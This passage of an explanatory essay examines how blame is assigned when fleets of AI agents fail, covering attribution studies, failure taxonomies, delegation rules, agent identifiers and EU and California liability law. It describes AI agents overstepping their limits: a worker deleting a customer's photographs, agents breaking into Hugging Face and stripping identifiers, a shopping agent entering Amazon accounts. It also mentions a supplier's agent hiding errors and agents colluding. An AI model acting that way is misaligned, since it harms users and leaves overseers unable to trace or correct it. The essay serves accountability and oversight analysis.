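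Better logs would help identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one method with and without the agents' inputs and a description of the system. The complete logs raised its accuracy from 17% to 30% for the step and from 54% to 66% for the agent. Accuracy for the step rose to 33% when they reran the system from a suspected step to see whether a correction would have helped.

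A model may also have more information about the cause than its answer shows. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of small models. With one model, Qwen 7B, a classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14.3%. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, which may explain part of the difference.

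People often disagree about the cause too. When two people labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Agreement was much higher in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where three people chose the same point of failure in 73.9% of 536 cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. It argues that many failures have several defensible causes, so a test with one correct answer makes models look worse than they are. Its dataset ranks steps by how many experts blame each one. An engineer could use this ranking to decide what to fix first, but a company facing a claim for damages could use it to support almost any argument.

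Studies also define the cause in different ways. Under the rule in Who&When, the planner caused the loss of Dana's photographs, because its instruction was the earliest step where more care would have prevented the loss. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable, so they would blame the reviewer if its job included catching this kind of mistake. Zhang, Feng and colleagues blame an instruction only if it already contained the error. The planner never mentioned photographs, so they would probably blame the worker. Each rule suggests a different repair: a clearer instruction, a stricter reviewer or a more cautious worker. These studies attribute failures only to parts of the system, so Dana would not count as the cause under any of the rules.

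Most of this work assumes that only one agent acts at each step, but agents in a fleet can act at the same time. Suppose Dana had kept a backup of the photographs. One worker might delete the originals because the backup exists, while another deletes the backup because the originals exist. Stopping either worker would have saved the photographs. Choosing the earliest error would mean blaming whichever worker acted a second sooner, which wouldn't help prevent the next failure.

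### Fourteen kinds of failure

An engineer who knows which agent failed still has to work out what kind of failure it was. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a list of 14 kinds from 150 records of agents at work. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers form categories from the material they read instead of starting with fixed ones. The annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

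| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | Ignoring requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information |
| Verification | 21% | Stopping too early, checking the wrong thing |

The deletion of the photographs involved all three categories. The planner assigned a vague task, the worker didn't ask what it meant, and the reviewer checked how much space the command would free but not what it would delete. Sorting a failure into a single category can therefore hide the other places where someone could have stopped it. The shares come from systems built in 2025 or earlier, so they may not describe current fleets. They also measure only how often each kind of failure occurs, and a rare kind could do the most damage.

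### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person could have known or controlled, and blaming the whole group, because its members' contributions differed.

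In a fleet, agents do most of the work. They took every step between Dana's goal and the loss of the photographs. The people involved had made their decisions earlier. Dana set the goal and didn't keep a backup, an engineer let agents delete files without approval, and a company sold a model that didn't check what "nobody needs" meant. Far fewer people were involved than would be in a government department, but each decision seemed harmless at the time, and none of these people knew about the folder.

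Ignorance is a weak excuse for Dana, though, because she didn't need to know about this particular folder to realise that agents with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. She approved only the goal, but she is still responsible for the permissions she gave the fleet.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist M. C. Elish, describes a different danger: a person can take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Blaming the pilots alone overlooks how automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

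Suppose Dana's harness had asked Sam, an employee, to approve a "cleanup of unused files", along with 200 other requests that day. Sam's name would appear in the log next to the deletion, although the request didn't list the files and Sam had only seconds to decide. The log would make Sam look more responsible than Dana, who had far more control over the fleet and benefited from the savings. The log would be fairer if it also recorded what Sam saw and how long Sam had to look at it.

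Elish's idea fits Sam well but Dana poorly. If owners could avoid responsibility by pointing out how little they had controlled each action, they would have a reason to control less.

### How the structure of the fleet changes the answer

In a planner tree, every task comes from the planner that owns that part of the project, so Dana can trace the deletion back through the assignments. The duties are also fairly clear. The planner had to give a safe instruction, the reviewer had to check it, and the person who set up the tree had to make sure some agent was responsible for protecting customers' data.

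On a shared task board, there may be no such assignment. One agent might post that old folders are filling the disk, a second might suggest clearing them, and a third might delete them. Another 50 agents might read the messages without objecting, because nobody had assigned them to check. It makes little sense to blame all 53. The people who set the board's rules had the best chance to prevent the loss, for instance by requiring a named reviewer for every deletion.

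When agents come from several companies, it can be unclear what counts as a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its list of failures with the one by Cemri and colleagues, who studied agents that shared a workspace and a coordinator. Some failures arise only when agents have private information and serve different clients. The same act can serve one client loyally and be a failure for another. For example, if a supplier's agent hides how often its own cleanup tool has deleted the wrong files, it protects the supplier but harms Dana.

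Contracts between the companies then largely determine who pays. Suppose Dana hires firm A, whose planner uses a cleanup agent from firm B, and B's agent makes the mistake. Dana's customers lose $50,000 and claim it from her. If A's contract with Dana caps A's liability at $10,000 and B's contract with A caps B's at $1,000, Dana bears $40,000 of the loss, A bears $9,000, and B, whose agent made the mistake, bears only $1,000.

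### Rules for passing on authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes rules for handing tasks from one agent to another. Under these rules, responsibility would pass back up the chain. If agent A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, then B must check C's work and answer to A for all of it. B also sends A a signed statement that it has checked C's part. A can then verify B's own work and B's checking without monitoring C.

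Authority narrows as it passes down the chain. B can give C only the permissions that C's part requires, and for risky work those permissions expire when C finishes. If Dana's planner had allowed the worker only to list files and move them to an archive, the worker could have misunderstood the task without destroying anything.

A planner should also keep dividing a task until each part can be checked. A program can check a list of folders that nobody has opened for two years, but it can't check which of them nobody needs. Under this rule, the planner would have given a worker the job of listing the unopened folders and might have left Dana to decide which ones nobody needs.

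For agents from different companies, Tomašev and colleagues suggest automatic contracts. The agent that takes on a task puts up a deposit. If the client challenges the result within a set time, a panel of people or agents can decide whether the agent loses its deposit. An error found later damages the agent's reputation, which affects the work it can get.

These financial rules help less within a single company's fleet. Dana's planner can't recover money from her worker, since both would be spending her money. Reputation is also an odd punishment for an agent that exists for an hour. It would have to attach to the model or the company that runs it, and a company with a bad record might start again under another name. A deposit large enough to matter may be more than small firms can afford.

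Signed statements prove that B claimed to have checked C's work, but not that B checked it well. Dana's reviewer could honestly have signed a statement that the command worked and would free the space. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that checks can fail and that people may disagree about subjective tasks. They also expect that most of these rules won't be applied to short, low-risk tasks, because the overhead could outweigh the value of the task.

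Narrower permissions are probably the most useful part of the proposal for an ordinary fleet, because they prevent some harm without anyone having to determine fault.

### Identifiers, logs and a named owner

Outsiders harmed by an agent first have to find out whose agent it was. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers and activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An identifier would show a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI agent, and could link to details of who built and runs that agent. An activity log would record the agent's inputs and actions so that investigators could reconstruct an incident.

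Logs can expose private information about users, and they give power to the companies that hold them. People who run agents on their own computers could also leave out the identifier or the log. In the attack on Hugging Face, identifiers might have led investigators to OpenAI sooner, but agents breaking into a company have good reason to remove them. A gateway could attach an identifier to each request, unless the agent has found a way around the gateway.

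An identifier is more useful if it leads to a person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that tie each agent to a human owner. In its example, Alice allows her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. A harness could do the same for a whole fleet by requiring a named owner before a run starts and attaching that name to every agent.

A named owner gives investigators and injured customers someone to contact, even if nobody can work out which of 1,000 agents made the mistake. But the owner can become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over. If Sam is the named owner of 50 runs but can't change their permissions or budgets, Dana can give angry customers Sam's name even though the runs get little supervision. An owner needs the authority to stop a run and enough time to follow it. The company should still pay for the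 harm, since an employee usually can't and has no share in the profits.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, providers must enable people to understand, override and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep logs for at least six months.

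These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Cleaning up a photo service isn't on the list, so Dana would have none of these duties even after they take effect. The Act also sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee. It is also unclear when a company that builds a fleet from another company's model becomes a provider as well as a deployer.

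The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by defects even if they weren't careless. That harm can include the loss of private data, so Dana's customers might have a claim against the company that made the agents. They might not receive much, because family photographs have little market value and compensation for distress depends on national law. Dana couldn't claim for her own business records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

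Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the claimant can demand the full amount from any of them. Both rules should help people harmed by a fleet with parts from several companies. But a court would still have to decide whether an agent that carries out a vague instruction foolishly is defective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national law still governs claims based on carelessness.

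Courts and lawmakers elsewhere have been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

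It is also unsettled whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to keep its shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. The judge found it likely that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

Under California's law, companies can still argue that their AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Both arguments could be hard to settle for a fleet. A company might test each agent alone, then say it couldn't have predicted what 1,000 of them would do together. This excuse should get less convincing as more incidents become known, and Anderson points out that researchers had warned of groups of agents combining or colluding before the recent incidents. A court trying to establish the cause couldn't rely much on a method that finds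 the step that caused the harm in a quarter of long runs.

### Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof

Attribution can be just as difficult when the result is good. After OpenAI's fleet resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from his work with Levent Alpöge. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also raised concerns about whether private material from Codex had contributed. OpenAI says it didn't access either researcher's user data while working on the proof, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appear different.

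The fleet's 2.7 million messages might show which agent first wrote down a crucial step, but not whether the model picked up the idea in training, because the messages only cover what happened after training. Even if OpenAI could prove that its agents found every step independently, people could still disagree about whether it should have contacted the two researchers before racing to solve a problem so close to theirs. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the million-dollar prize, Axios reports, so it hasn't had to say who should share it.
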